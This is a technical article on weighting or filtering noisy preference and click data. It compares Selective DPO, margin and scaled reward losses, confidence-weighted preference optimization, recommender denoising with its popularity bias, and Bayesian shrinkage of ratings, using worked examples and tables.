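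The selected tenth beat a random tenth every time, but it beat the full dataset only on SHP. Qi and colleagues also used DPO to train language models with 8 billion parameters. On three of the four datasets, training on the selected pairs gave a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than training on all pairs, most clearly on Skywork (20.6% against 18.1%).

Length explains part of the gain. The selected Skywork replies are longer than average, and a reward model trained on the longest tenth of the pairs scored 73.0, about a quarter of the way from the random tenth's score to the selected tenth's.

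### How far do the two studies conflict?

The two measures of difficulty are nearly the same quantity, because the loss, $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$, falls as the gap widens. If both methods used the same model to measure difficulty, Selective DPO would keep the 50% of pairs with the widest gaps and the other method would keep the 10% with the narrowest, so their training sets would not overlap. The designs also differ in other ways.

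| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty measured by | Six models trained from the same starting point as the final model | A separate model, already trained on preferences |
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
| Main comparison | All pairs | All pairs and a random 10% |
| Models trained | Language models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Reward models, 2 billion; language models, 8 billion |

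The choice of measuring model may explain some of the conflict, since a pair that is hard for a half-trained model may be easy for one with more training. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Gao and colleagues found that different models broadly agree on which pairs are hard. When Qi and colleagues measured gaps with three families of models, the resulting reward models scored between 74.9 and 75.9 on Skywork. So the method doesn't depend on one particular model, though the three families may not have selected the same pairs.

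UltraFeedback is the one dataset that both groups used. A language model trained on the hardest tenth of its pairs had a length-corrected win rate of 18.4%, the same as with all the data and far above its starting point of 2.6%. This contradicts the strong claim that hard pairs hinder training, but it doesn't show whether training on the easier half would have worked better.

Qi and colleagues compared their method with Selective DPO, which scored lower. However, they describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which differs from the procedure in Gao and colleagues' paper. They also had it keep only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% and warned that keeping a very small share limits training to the simplest examples. A fair test would train one model on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pairs, all ranked by the same measuring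 model.

A high loss or a negative gap shows that a model disagrees with the label, but not which of them is wrong, so the practical lesson for developers is narrower than either paper's title suggests. Developers could check a sample of such pairs by hand to learn whether a cutoff would remove labeling mistakes or correctly labeled arithmetic examples.

### Preference strength as a graded cutoff

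Instead of dropping weak preferences, a developer can make them count for less. One way is the margin loss, which Meta's team used for *Llama 2* (2023):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

Here $m$ is larger the stronger the stated preference. Lambert gives the example of two replies rated 5 and 2, for which $m$ is 3. The other way is Wang and colleagues' weighted loss from the previous section, which they call scaled Bradley-Terry:

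$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Wang and colleagues set $m$ to 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and compared the losses that result.

| Margin between chosen and rejected reply | Label | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
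| −1 | Much better | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

How strongly a pair moves the model depends on the slope of the loss. If $d$ is the model's current margin, the slope has magnitude $\sigma(m - d)$ for the margin loss and $m\,\sigma(-d)$ for the scaled loss. For a "much better" pair with $m = 3$, these are 0.5 and 0.14 if the model already ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 3, and 1.0 and 2.9 if it gets the pair wrong by the same amount. The margin loss therefore keeps widening gaps that are already correct, while the scaled loss concentrates on serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues see this as a side benefit, since annotators are less likely to err about which reply is much better. When annotators do err, though, the scaled loss gives their mistake three times the weight.

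The two losses also treat divided opinion differently. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, and everyone on both sides calls their favorite "much better". The scaled loss multiplies every vote by 3, so the best reward difference remains 0.41. Under the margin loss it becomes 2.32, which implies that 91% of people prefer A. If everyone says "slightly better", the margin loss gives 0.73, or 68%. The required margin thus exaggerates the majority, and the exaggeration grows with the strength of preference on both sides. *Llama 2* reports a similar effect, in which the margin term pushed rewards toward the extremes, nearly splitting them into two groups, and a larger $m$ strengthened this pattern.

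In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the scaled loss scored higher on RewardBench than the plain loss, while the margin loss scored the same overall as the plain loss. The margin loss also had the lowest score of the three, 78.5, in the category that compares good replies with great ones. The team then further trained a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings and scored 93.0 by itself. Only the scaled loss improved it, to 93.7, while the margin loss left it at 93.0 and the plain loss lowered it to 92.7.

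The margin loss assigns a loss of 2.13 to a correct margin of 1, which Wang and colleagues suggest may push a model away from correct predictions. For that pair, however, reducing the loss widens the correct margin. The harm more likely comes from the model's parameters continuing to change to widen margins that were already correct. *HelpSteer3-Preference* chose the scaled loss based on this comparison and did not repeat it.

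More data may make strength labels less useful. Meta's team removed the margin term for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew, and Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a margin helped when applied to all the data but added little on strong preferences alone, where the two replies already differed greatly.

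The stated strength of a preference also depends on the annotator. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one company's annotators judged general, science and coding tasks and often chose "better". Another company's annotators judged the multilingual tasks and chose "slightly better" more often. The prompts may have differed in difficulty, or the companies may have trained their annotators differently. Either way, keeping only pairs rated "better" or stronger would remove a larger share of the multilingual pairs.

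*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids this problem by using data on which of two preferences is stronger, so nobody has to rate a preference on a fixed scale. The model's margin on the weaker pair serves as $m$ for the stronger pair. Training treats that margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

### Weighting by a weak model's confidence

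Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replace the annotators' stated strength with the confidence of a small language model. Their method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), first trains a model of 125 million or 500 million parameters on human choices, typically 30% of the dataset. This weak model then labels the remaining pairs, and a larger model trains on those labels. If the weak model scores the two replies $s^+$ and $s^-$, with $s^+$ the higher, the pair gets the weight

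$$C = 2\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 1$$

A difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 4 gives 0.96. This formula is well justified if the weak model's probabilities are accurate, because $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ is then the chance that its label is right, and $C$ equals $1 - 2\varepsilon$, the best weight in the noise calculation above. However, the weak models agreed with human choices only about 65% of the time on average, and their confidence may not be reliable on unfamiliar pairs.

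Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model preferred a trained model's reply to the same model's reply before preference training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this share rose as they kept fewer, more confident labels, from 66.7% with all labels to 70.0% with the top 30%. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, CW-PO scored 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping the top 30% of labels and 67.5% for keeping the top 40%.

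That comparison is weaker than it looks. CW-PO beat the better cutoff by 0.6 to 3.9 points in five combinations and by 10.6 in the sixth, which accounts for half of the total gain. Every result comes from a single run, and the cutoff and CW-PO experiments may have used different settings. On one dataset, Afzali and colleagues report a score of 61.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on human labels in their cutoff results, but 71.1% in their CW-PO results. The cutoff's 71.3% is 9.5 points above the first baseline, while CW-PO's 75.2% is 4.1 points above the second. In theory, weighting should beat a cutoff, and it saves the developer from choosing one, but these results don't establish how large the advantage is.

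The advantage over an earlier method that used a weak model's labels without weights is also hard to interpret. The earlier method trained its weak model differently, and its labels agreed with human choices about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the newer method, so better labels could account for some of the improvement. On the same dataset, the advantage was 10 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 3.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, and slightly negative for a 14-billion-parameter model. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models handle difficult pairs better, although a stronger starting model also leaves less room for improvement.

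### Which hard cases get worse?

An average can rise while results on hard cases fall. Suppose a test has 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones. If accuracy goes from 90% to 94% on the easy prompts and from 60% to 50% on the hard ones, the overall score rises from 84% to 85.2%. The main results for Selective DPO and CW-PO are averages of this kind, so we can't tell from them whether results on hard prompts improved or got worse. A method that discounts doubtful pairs is likely to do worst on prompts that resemble those pairs.

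All four models scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral 7B had the largest gap, scoring 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after ordinary DPO, compared with 40.7% before either. The other three scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's low score partly to the missing mathematical examples and partly to format, since the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%.

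On all four datasets in Qi and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained only on hard pairs (those with the smallest gaps) scored lower in RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, than models trained on all pairs. On Skywork, the reasoning score fell from 83.5 to 61.4, while the score in the category that compares good replies with great ones rose from 68.9 to 77.9. Both categories are hard in some sense, so a single "hard" score would have hidden the difference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a benchmark that instead calls a comparison hard if the worse reply is longer or more elaborately formatted.

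*Llama 2* reports reward model accuracy by how strongly annotators said they preferred one reply. Without a margin term, the model agreed with annotators on 79.1% of the pairs with the strongest preferences and 54.5% of those with the weakest, barely better than guessing. Adding the margin helped on pairs where one reply was clearly better, which the model already judged most accurately.

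## Why do confidence weights in recommenders favor popular items?

Confidence weights can add to the influence popular items already have on training when a developer gives more weight to items that a person has used many times, or less weight to clicks that the model predicts poorly.

Recommending popular items is often sensible, since many of them are good. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) therefore discusses one definition of popularity bias that counts only recommending popular items more often than their popularity justifies. This can create a loop in which recommended items collect more clicks and the next version of the model trains on those clicks. The survey cites a field test at a North American retailer where a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones even more, so overall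 sales became less varied.

### Counting views as confidence

In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, described a television recommender trained on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes. The viewers had rated nothing, so the team derived two numbers from each viewing record. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ watched any of show $i$ and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

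$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the number of full viewings, so watching 70% of a show once gives $r = 0.7$. Hu and colleagues found that $\alpha = 40$ worked well. Their model is a matrix factorization, which describes each user by a short list of numbers $x_u$ and each show by another list $y_i$, and predicts the preference from the product of the two. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{T} y_i)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\right)$$

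The first sum includes every show a user never watched, with a weight of 1. The second part penalizes large parameters.

Some boxes had recorded the same program for hours every day, so their viewing counts reached the hundreds. Hu and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic form in their experiments, $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\log(1 + r_{ui}/\epsilon)$, with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The weights below use $\alpha = 40$ in both formulas.

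| Viewing record | Linear weight | Logarithmic weight |
|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 1 | 1 |
| Watched 1% of the show | 1.4 | 554 |
| Watched once | 41 | 738 |
| Watched 10 times | 401 | 830 |
| Watched 100 times | 4,001 | 922 |

A hundred viewings get about 98 times the weight of one under the linear form, but only 1.25 times under the logarithmic form. The logarithmic form also gives someone who flips past a show three quarters of the weight of someone who watches it to the end. Hu and colleagues suspected that people leave the television on after the show they wanted, so they reduced $r$ for later shows on the same channel, by 99% at the fifth show. With the logarithm, that 99% reduction lowers the weight by only a quarter.

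The weights did improve the recommendations. Hu and colleagues ranked all shows for each user, then checked where the shows that the user first watched in the following week fell in the list. With 100 numbers describing each user and each show, these shows were on average 8.56% of the way down the list with confidence weights and 10.49% without them. A list sorted by popularity alone gave 16.46%. Since the logarithmic weights barely distinguish one viewing from a hundred, most of the gain probably came from weighting watched shows above unwatched ones, and little from counting viewings. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported a consistent result in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*. They tuned a version that gives every observed item the same weight, and it beat all other methods on at least half of the comparisons across four benchmarks.

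Hu and colleagues intended the count to express confidence and not strength of preference, because a person may love a film and watch it once, yet watch a series they merely like every week. But only watched shows can have a weight above 1, so the weight depends on the outcome, and weights of that kind change the fitted preference. Suppose a model gives each show a single score for all users. If a share $s$ of users watched the show and each of them has weight $c$, the best score $\hat{y}$ satisfies

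$$\frac{\hat{y}}{1-\hat{y}} = c\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With linear weights, a film that 1% of users watched once gets a score of 0.29, while a series that 1% of users watched ten times each gets 0.80. The logarithmic weights give the film 0.88 and the series 0.89. Linear weights thus favor items that people watch repeatedly, which in television means series. A personalized model can distinguish the series' viewers from other users, so the distortion should be smaller there.

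Hu and colleagues divided the test viewings into 15 equal groups by the popularity of the show and found that their model was much more accurate on popular shows. They write that the model tends to stay with "safe recommendations of familiar shows". They did not publish the same breakdown for the unweighted model, so the gap may have nothing to do with the confidence weights.

The penalty on large parameters is another possible cause. In a simplified model that ignores unwatched pairs and gives all $n$ viewers of a show a target of 1, a show with score $y$ has a loss of $n(1-y)^2 + \lambda y^2$, and the best score is $n/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, a show with 1,000 viewers gets 0.99 and a show with ten gets 0.50. Rendle and colleagues describe making the penalty grow with the number of viewers. If it grows in proportion, the best score in the simplified model becomes $1/(1+\lambda)$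 for every show.

### Weighting the items that people did not click

A confidence weight can also work against popular items. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback*, weight the missing clicks. They reason that users have probably heard of a popular item, so a user who hasn't clicked on it is more likely to be uninterested. If $f_i$ is item $i$'s share of all clicks, each missing click on it has weight

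$$c_i = c_0\,\frac{f_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j f_j^{\,a}}$$

where $c_0$ sets the total weight of missing data. An exponent $a$ of 0 treats all items alike, and He and colleagues found that 0.5 usually works well. With that value, an item with 100 times as many clicks gets ten times the weight on each missing one.

Suppose that out of 100,000 users, 10,000 clicked on a popular item and 100 on a rare one, and each click has weight 1. The best single scores are then:

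| Weighting of missing clicks | Weight, popular : rare | Score, popular | Score, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.055 : 0.055 | 0.67 | 0.018 |
| By popularity | 0.1 : 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.091 |

The popular item still ranks first, but its score is now about six times the rare item's instead of 37 times. This is an improvement if the assumption about awareness holds, but that assumption can fail. For example, someone who has already seen a famous film elsewhere may love it and never click on it.

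### Does another play make a preference more certain?

Using play counts as confidence weights assumes that each additional play makes it more certain that the person likes the item. In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks on the music service Deezer. They counted an interaction as a listen if it lasted at least 30 seconds, and otherwise as a skip. They grouped interactions by how often the user had already listened to the track and estimated the chance of another listen in each group, using a weak prior centered on 50%.

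The chance of listening rose with the first few plays, peaked at around ten, and then fell. This inverted U matches earlier psychological research, in which people come to like something as it grows familiar and later tire of it. A user on their fortieth play may therefore be more likely to skip than one on their tenth, but a formula like $1 + \alpha r$ gives the user with forty plays about four times the weight.

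Part of the decline may arise because Sguerra and colleagues removed every user-track pair with more than 57 repeats, which was 1% of pairs. A listener who played a track 80 times would have added a listen to every group along the way, and those listens are missing. The effect is strongest near 57 plays and should matter much less around the peak.

The time since the last listen also mattered. Users were especially likely to listen again when they replayed a track at once or about a day later. Sguerra and colleagues combined play count and elapsed time into a grid and estimated the chance of listening, $\pi$, for each cell, along with $h$, the width of the interval that contains 95% of the probability. From these they built weights for each user and track. One sums $\pi$ over all the user's interactions with the track, another takes the logarithm of that sum plus one, and a third also uses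 the interval width:

$$w = \sum_i \frac{\pi_i}{k + h_i}$$

The constant $k$ keeps a very narrow interval from producing an enormous weight. With $k = 0.1$ and $\pi = 0.7$, an interaction in a well-populated cell with $h = 0.02$ contributes 5.8, and one in a sparse cell with $h = 0.2$ contributes 2.3. The third weight therefore favors common listening patterns over rare ones. Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that a user who keeps listening to one track at very high play counts falls into cells with a low $\pi$ and a wide interval. Each further play by such a user thus adds little weight, even though the user's preference is very clear.

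They trained Hu and colleagues' matrix factorization model with each weight, on Deezer data and on a public dataset from the music site Last.fm. For each user, they held out two tracks that the user later played for the first time, and measured how many appeared in the top ten recommendations.

| Weight | Deezer | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plays | 2.385% | 3.304% |
| Logarithm of plays | 2.360% | 3.434% |
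| Sum of $\pi$ | 2.424% | 3.435% |
| Logarithm of the sum of $\pi$ | 2.366% | 3.510% |
| Sum of $\pi$ with interval width | 2.467% | 3.330% |

The best new weight beats the best count-based weight by 0.08 percentage points on each dataset. This is about 34 more tracks out of 41,600 on Deezer and about six out of 8,200 on Last.fm. Both differences are statistically significant across repeated runs, but the runs varied only the random starting values, not the users or tracks. The winning weight also differs between the datasets, and the weight that uses the interval width does worse than a plain logarithm on Last.fm. The Deezer results for the logarithm of the sum exactly match those for another baseline that adjusts for popularity, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

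One would expect small gains from this design. All three weights are sums over interactions or logarithms of such sums, so a track with 40 plays still gets more weight than a track with ten, despite the inverted U. At least half of the user-track pairs have only one play, so their weight comes entirely from the prior. The experiment therefore adjusts the counts slightly and doesn't test what would happen if confidence fell after the tenth play. It also didn't measure whether the new weights changed how often the recommender suggested popular tracks.

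### Treating a high loss as a sign of error

Most clicks are never repeated, so click counts can't show which were mistakes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, use the training loss instead. They trained a neural recommender, NeuMF, on clicks from the news dataset Adressa and classed a click as false if the user left the article within ten seconds. Early in training, the false clicks had clearly higher losses than the genuine ones. By the end of training, the two losses were about the same because the network had memorized both kinds of click.

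They proposed two ways to use this early difference. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of a click that did happen, its loss is $-\log\hat{y}$. Truncated cross-entropy sets the loss to zero whenever it exceeds a cutoff, so the click has no effect on that training step. Wang and colleagues adjust the cutoff so that the share of dropped examples starts at zero and rises steadily to a maximum, which gives the model time to learn before it starts discarding clicks. Reweighted cross-entropy keeps every click but multiplies its loss:

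$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat{y}^{\,\beta}\log\hat{y}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, a click that the model predicted with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.98. At a probability of 0.1 the weight is 0.63, and at 0.01 it is 0.40. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't reduce its loss by making the weight smaller.

On test sets without false clicks, truncation improved three recommenders by 5% to 13% on average over three datasets, but individual results changed between the two versions of the work. In the 2020 paper, truncation raised NeuMF's recall in the top three on Adressa (the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top three recommendations) from 0.109 to 0.142. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), the expanded version, gives 0.142 for NeuMF without denoising, so the gain on Adressa disappeared. On Amazon-book, a dataset of book purchases,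 the gain in the top 50 grew from 18% to 42%.

Truncation also discards mostly genuine data. In one experiment on Amazon-book, it dropped nearly half of the purchases that buyers later rated below three stars, but only about 10% of the purchases it dropped had ratings that low. That share is twice what dropping purchases at random would give, and Wang and colleagues consider the loss of genuine data worthwhile because recommendations improved. In the 2021 version, they acknowledge that some hard examples are more informative than easy ones and describe the choice as a trade-off between denoising and learning.

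If nine out of ten discarded purchases are genuine, it matters which users and items they involve. Wang and colleagues checked whether their methods hurt users with few purchases and found gains for every group of users, from the least active to the most. They did not run the same check on items with few purchases.

### The head-tail signal ratio

*When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) examines rare items. A model has few examples of a rare item to learn from, so it may predict even genuine clicks on it badly. A rule that gives less weight to examples with high loss would then reduce the influence of rare items further.

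To measure this, they compare the total weight on clicks for popular items (the head) with the total weight on clicks for rare ones (the tail). If $P_H$ and $P_T$ are the two groups' shares of all clicks, and $\bar{w}_H$ and $\bar{w}_T$ their average weights, the head-tail signal ratio is

$$B = \frac{\bar{w}_H\,P_H}{\bar{w}_T\,P_T}$$

Suppose that 80% of clicks are on head items and 20% are on tail items, a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If denoising gives head clicks an average weight of 0.9 and tail clicks 0.6, the ratio becomes 0.72/0.12, or 6, and the model trains as if head items had supplied 86% of the clicks. With $\beta = 0.2$, the reweighted loss would produce these weights if the model predicted every head click with a probability of about 0.59 and every tail click with a probability of about 0.08.

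Zeng and colleagues prove that denoising raises the ratio under two conditions. The weight must fall as the loss rises, and a larger share of tail clicks than of head clicks must have a loss above any given threshold.

The proof divides the ratio with weights by the ratio without them, which cancels the shares of clicks and leaves $\bar{w}_H/\bar{w}_T$. Tail losses are shifted upward and weights fall with loss, so tail clicks have a lower average weight and the quotient is above 1. This requires the weight to change over the range where the losses differ. For example, a cutoff above every loss drops nothing and leaves the ratio unchanged.

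A higher average loss in the tail would not be enough to make a loss cutoff favor popular items. Suppose every tail click has a loss of 1.5, while 80% of head clicks have a loss of 0.5 and the other 20% have a loss of 3. The tail has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.0. But a cutoff of 2 drops a fifth of the head clicks and no tail clicks, so the ratio of head to tail clicks falls from 4 to 3.2.

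The theorem doesn't establish how often real data meet the second condition. Zeng and colleagues show one example, a matrix factorization model called GMF trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. Early in training, the losses for genuine clicks on tail items overlapped with those for false clicks, and some were even higher. They present this as an illustration and don't claim that it holds for other models or datasets.

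A higher ratio isn't always harmful. If 40% of tail clicks were mistakes, an average weight of 0.6 on the tail would be about right. The ratio shows how the weight was distributed, but judging whether that distribution is right also requires knowing which clicks were genuine.

The same argument could apply to a chatbot's reward model, with comparisons about unusual kinds of requests in place of clicks on unpopular items. A filter that keeps the pairs with the lowest loss, as Selective DPO does, could remove a larger share of these comparisons than of others. The experiments on Selective DPO did not measure whether this happens.

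### Weakening the filter for rare items

Zeng and colleagues propose popularity-aware denoising (PAD), which reduces the strength of the filter for rare items. If $w$ is the weight from an existing denoising method, the new weight is

$$w_{\text{PAD}} = (1 - s_i) + s_i\,w, \qquad s_i = \left(\frac{\text{clicks on item } i}{\text{clicks on the most popular item}}\right)^{\eta}$$

The most popular item has $s_i = 1$ and keeps its original weight. With $\eta = 0.5$, the value that Zeng and colleagues mainly use, an item with 1% as many clicks has $s_i = 0.1$, so a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.96. They justify the higher weight by arguing that people often click on popular items because the site displays them prominently, whereas a click on a rare item is more likely to be deliberate.

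If every head item in the example were as popular as the top one and every tail item had 1% as many clicks, PAD would give average weights of 0.9 for head items and 0.96 for tail items. The head-tail ratio would then be 3.75, below the 4 of unweighted training. Even an item with a quarter of the top item's clicks has $s_i = 0.5$, so PAD halves the strength of the filter for it. Much of PAD's effect therefore comes from denoising less. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead weights clicks by inverse exposure, which can raise the weight of a tail click well above that of a head click.

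Zeng and colleagues tested PAD on MovieLens film ratings and on the Amazon-book and Yelp datasets. They used GMF, NeuMF and LightGCN, which passes information along the network of users and items. The table gives recall in the top 50 recommendations, with PAD applied to a form of the reweighted loss.

| Dataset and model | No denoising | Reweighted | Truncated | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GMF | 0.1998 | 0.1985 | 0.2065 | 0.2085 |
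| MovieLens, NeuMF | 0.1974 | 0.1989 | 0.1965 | 0.2081 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.1938 | 0.1995 | 0.1961 | 0.2018 |
| Amazon-book, GMF | 0.1222 | 0.1231 | 0.1294 | 0.1369 |
| Amazon-book, NeuMF | 0.1104 | 0.1086 | 0.1192 | 0.1279 |
| Amazon-book, LightGCN | 0.1766 | 0.1394 | 0.1351 | 0.1749 |
| Yelp, GMF | 0.0857 | 0.0868 | 0.0885 | 0.0971 |
| Yelp, NeuMF | 0.0728 | 0.0772 | 0.0748 | 0.0802 |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 0.1215 | 0.0932 | 0.0989 | 0.1140 |

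With GMF and NeuMF, PAD outperformed the other methods on all three datasets, improving on plain training by 4% to 16%. But with LightGCN on Yelp, plain training beat every denoising method. The reweighted loss lowered recall by 23%, truncation by 19% and PAD by 6%. Results on Amazon-book were similar, though PAD came within 1% of plain training. Zeng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that LightGCN already smooths out noise by combining information from neighboring users and items, which leaves less for denoising to correct. This is plausible, since for a rare item with three clicks, LightGCN can use information from the other items those three users chose.

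They also tested the method from *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System* (2025), which compares each click's loss with the same user's other losses. This allows for users with unusual tastes, but a click on a rare item may still have one of that user's highest losses. With LightGCN on Yelp, the method's recall was 0.1059, higher than that of both simpler loss-based rules but lower than that of plain training. With GMF on Yelp and Amazon-book, its results matched those of plain training to four decimal places, so it seems to have had almost no effect there.

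Zeng and colleagues tested whether denoising concentrated recommendations on fewer items by measuring how many different items appeared in users' top 50 and how evenly the recommendations were spread. The existing denoising methods often scored lower than plain training on both measures, especially later in training, and PAD generally recovered some of the loss, which fits the theorem. But a recommender can show more rare items without choosing them well, and the study doesn't report recall separately for popular and rare items.

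### How reliable are the gains?

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that each figure in the table comes from a single run. The differences of 1% to 5% on MovieLens, which has only 943 users, could easily be chance. The drop of about a fifth for LightGCN on Yelp is harder to dismiss. Another problem with the MovieLens results is that the study counts every rating below five stars as false feedback, so the filter is supposed to remove even a film that someone gave four stars.

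Some of PAD's advantage may also come from how the final model was chosen. Developers usually save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on validation data. In denoising experiments, the validation data contain false clicks and the test data don't, so the version that does best in validation may not do best on the test. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2025) had already studied this problem in *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?*, comparing six denoising methods over 73 combinations of method, model and dataset. No method won consistently, and none helped much on Adressa, where about 60% of clicks were false. Training without denoising but ignoring the 20% of validation clicks with the highest losses sometimes matched or beat the best denoising methods.

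PAD uses the same selection rule, and the 2026 paper doesn't make clear whether the competing methods did too. If they did not, part of the gain in the table comes from better model selection. The rule also has the weakness the paper warns about. If genuine clicks on rare items have high losses, ignoring high-loss validation clicks removes rare items from the data used to choose which model to keep.

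Zeng and colleagues also retrained the models on Yelp with BPR, a pairwise loss that compares a clicked item with an unclicked one. Switching to BPR without denoising raised GMF's recall from 0.0857 to 0.1040, more than any denoising method achieved with the original loss. Adding PAD raised it a further 8%, to 0.1121. With BPR, truncation cut NeuMF's recall almost in half, from 0.0896 to 0.0464. PAD barely changed LightGCN's recall, which was 0.1381 without denoising and 0.1382 with PAD.

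## What does Bayesian shrinkage do to cases with little data?

Bayesian shrinkage keeps a new response in the ranking, whereas requiring a minimum number of ratings would exclude it until it had enough. The response's estimated score starts at the prior value, which is the developer's best guess, and depends less on that guess as ratings accumulate.

### The prior as extra ratings

Let $\theta$ be the share of users that a response would please if everybody rated it. The usual prior for such a share is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The probability of $s$ thumbs-up in $n$ ratings is proportional to $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, the posterior, with parameters $a+s$ and $b+n-s$. Its mean is

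$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n} = w\,\frac{s}{n} + (1-w)\,\frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+a+b}$$

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior mean. The prior has the same effect as $a+b$ extra ratings, $a$ of them thumbs-up. Here are the posterior means for the chatbot's four responses under three priors.

| Response | Record | Beta(5,5) | Beta(50,50) | Beta(70,30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
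| A | 600 of 1,000 | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.609 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.650 | 0.527 | 0.709 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 0.583 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| D | 30 of 60 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

Which of A, B and C ranks first depends on the strength of the prior. With a prior mean of 0.5, C leads if the prior is worth fewer than two ratings, B leads from there up to about 21, and the popular A leads beyond that.

The prior mean matters as much. Under Beta(70,30), A drops to last place, behind D, although A has the better record and far more ratings. Shrinkage lowers the scores of rare items whose records are above the prior mean and raises the scores of those below it, so by itself it favors neither popular nor rare items.

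A developer can build this into reward training by adding $a$ thumbs-up and $b$ thumbs-down to the click loss for each response. With Beta(5,5), C's best score is $\log(7/5) = 0.34$ instead of infinity, while A's stays at about 0.40. Like soft labels, the extra votes keep their effect no matter how long training lasts.

### Estimating the prior from the data

Empirical Bayes replaces the developer's guess with an estimate from other items. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, derive the best strength for this prior. Suppose the true rates in a group of items have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. An estimate that gives weight $w$ to an item's own record and $1-w$ to the group mean has an expected squared error of

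$$w^2\,\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\,\tau^2$$

The first term comes from luck in the item's own ratings, and the second from real differences between the item and its group. The error is smallest when

$$w = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2} - 1$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the prior, $a+b$ in the Beta formula. With a mean of 0.5, $\kappa$ is about 10 if true approval rates typically differ by 15 percentage points, and about 100 if they differ by 5. The choice between Beta(5,5) and Beta(50,50) is thus a question about how much responses really vary.

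Luck makes the observed rates vary more than the true ones, so Han and colleagues subtract the variation that luck alone would produce. For A to D, the squared distances from the pooled rate of 0.597, each multiplied by the number of ratings, add up to 1.31. Luck alone would give about 0.72. Their formula divides the excess by 132.7, which depends only on how many ratings each response has. This gives $\tau = 0.067$ and $\kappa = 53$, and the estimates become 0.600 for A, 0.629 for B, 0.612 for C and 0.546 for D.

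B leads again, even though this prior is much stronger than Beta(5,5), because the prior mean is now 0.597. A practically determined that mean by supplying 93% of the ratings. C ends up just above A because its estimate starts close to A's average and its only two ratings are both thumbs-up. If popular responses became popular because they were good, this starting point is too high for new ones. Four responses are also far too few to estimate $\tau$ well, which is why Han and colleagues pool the excess variation from many groups.

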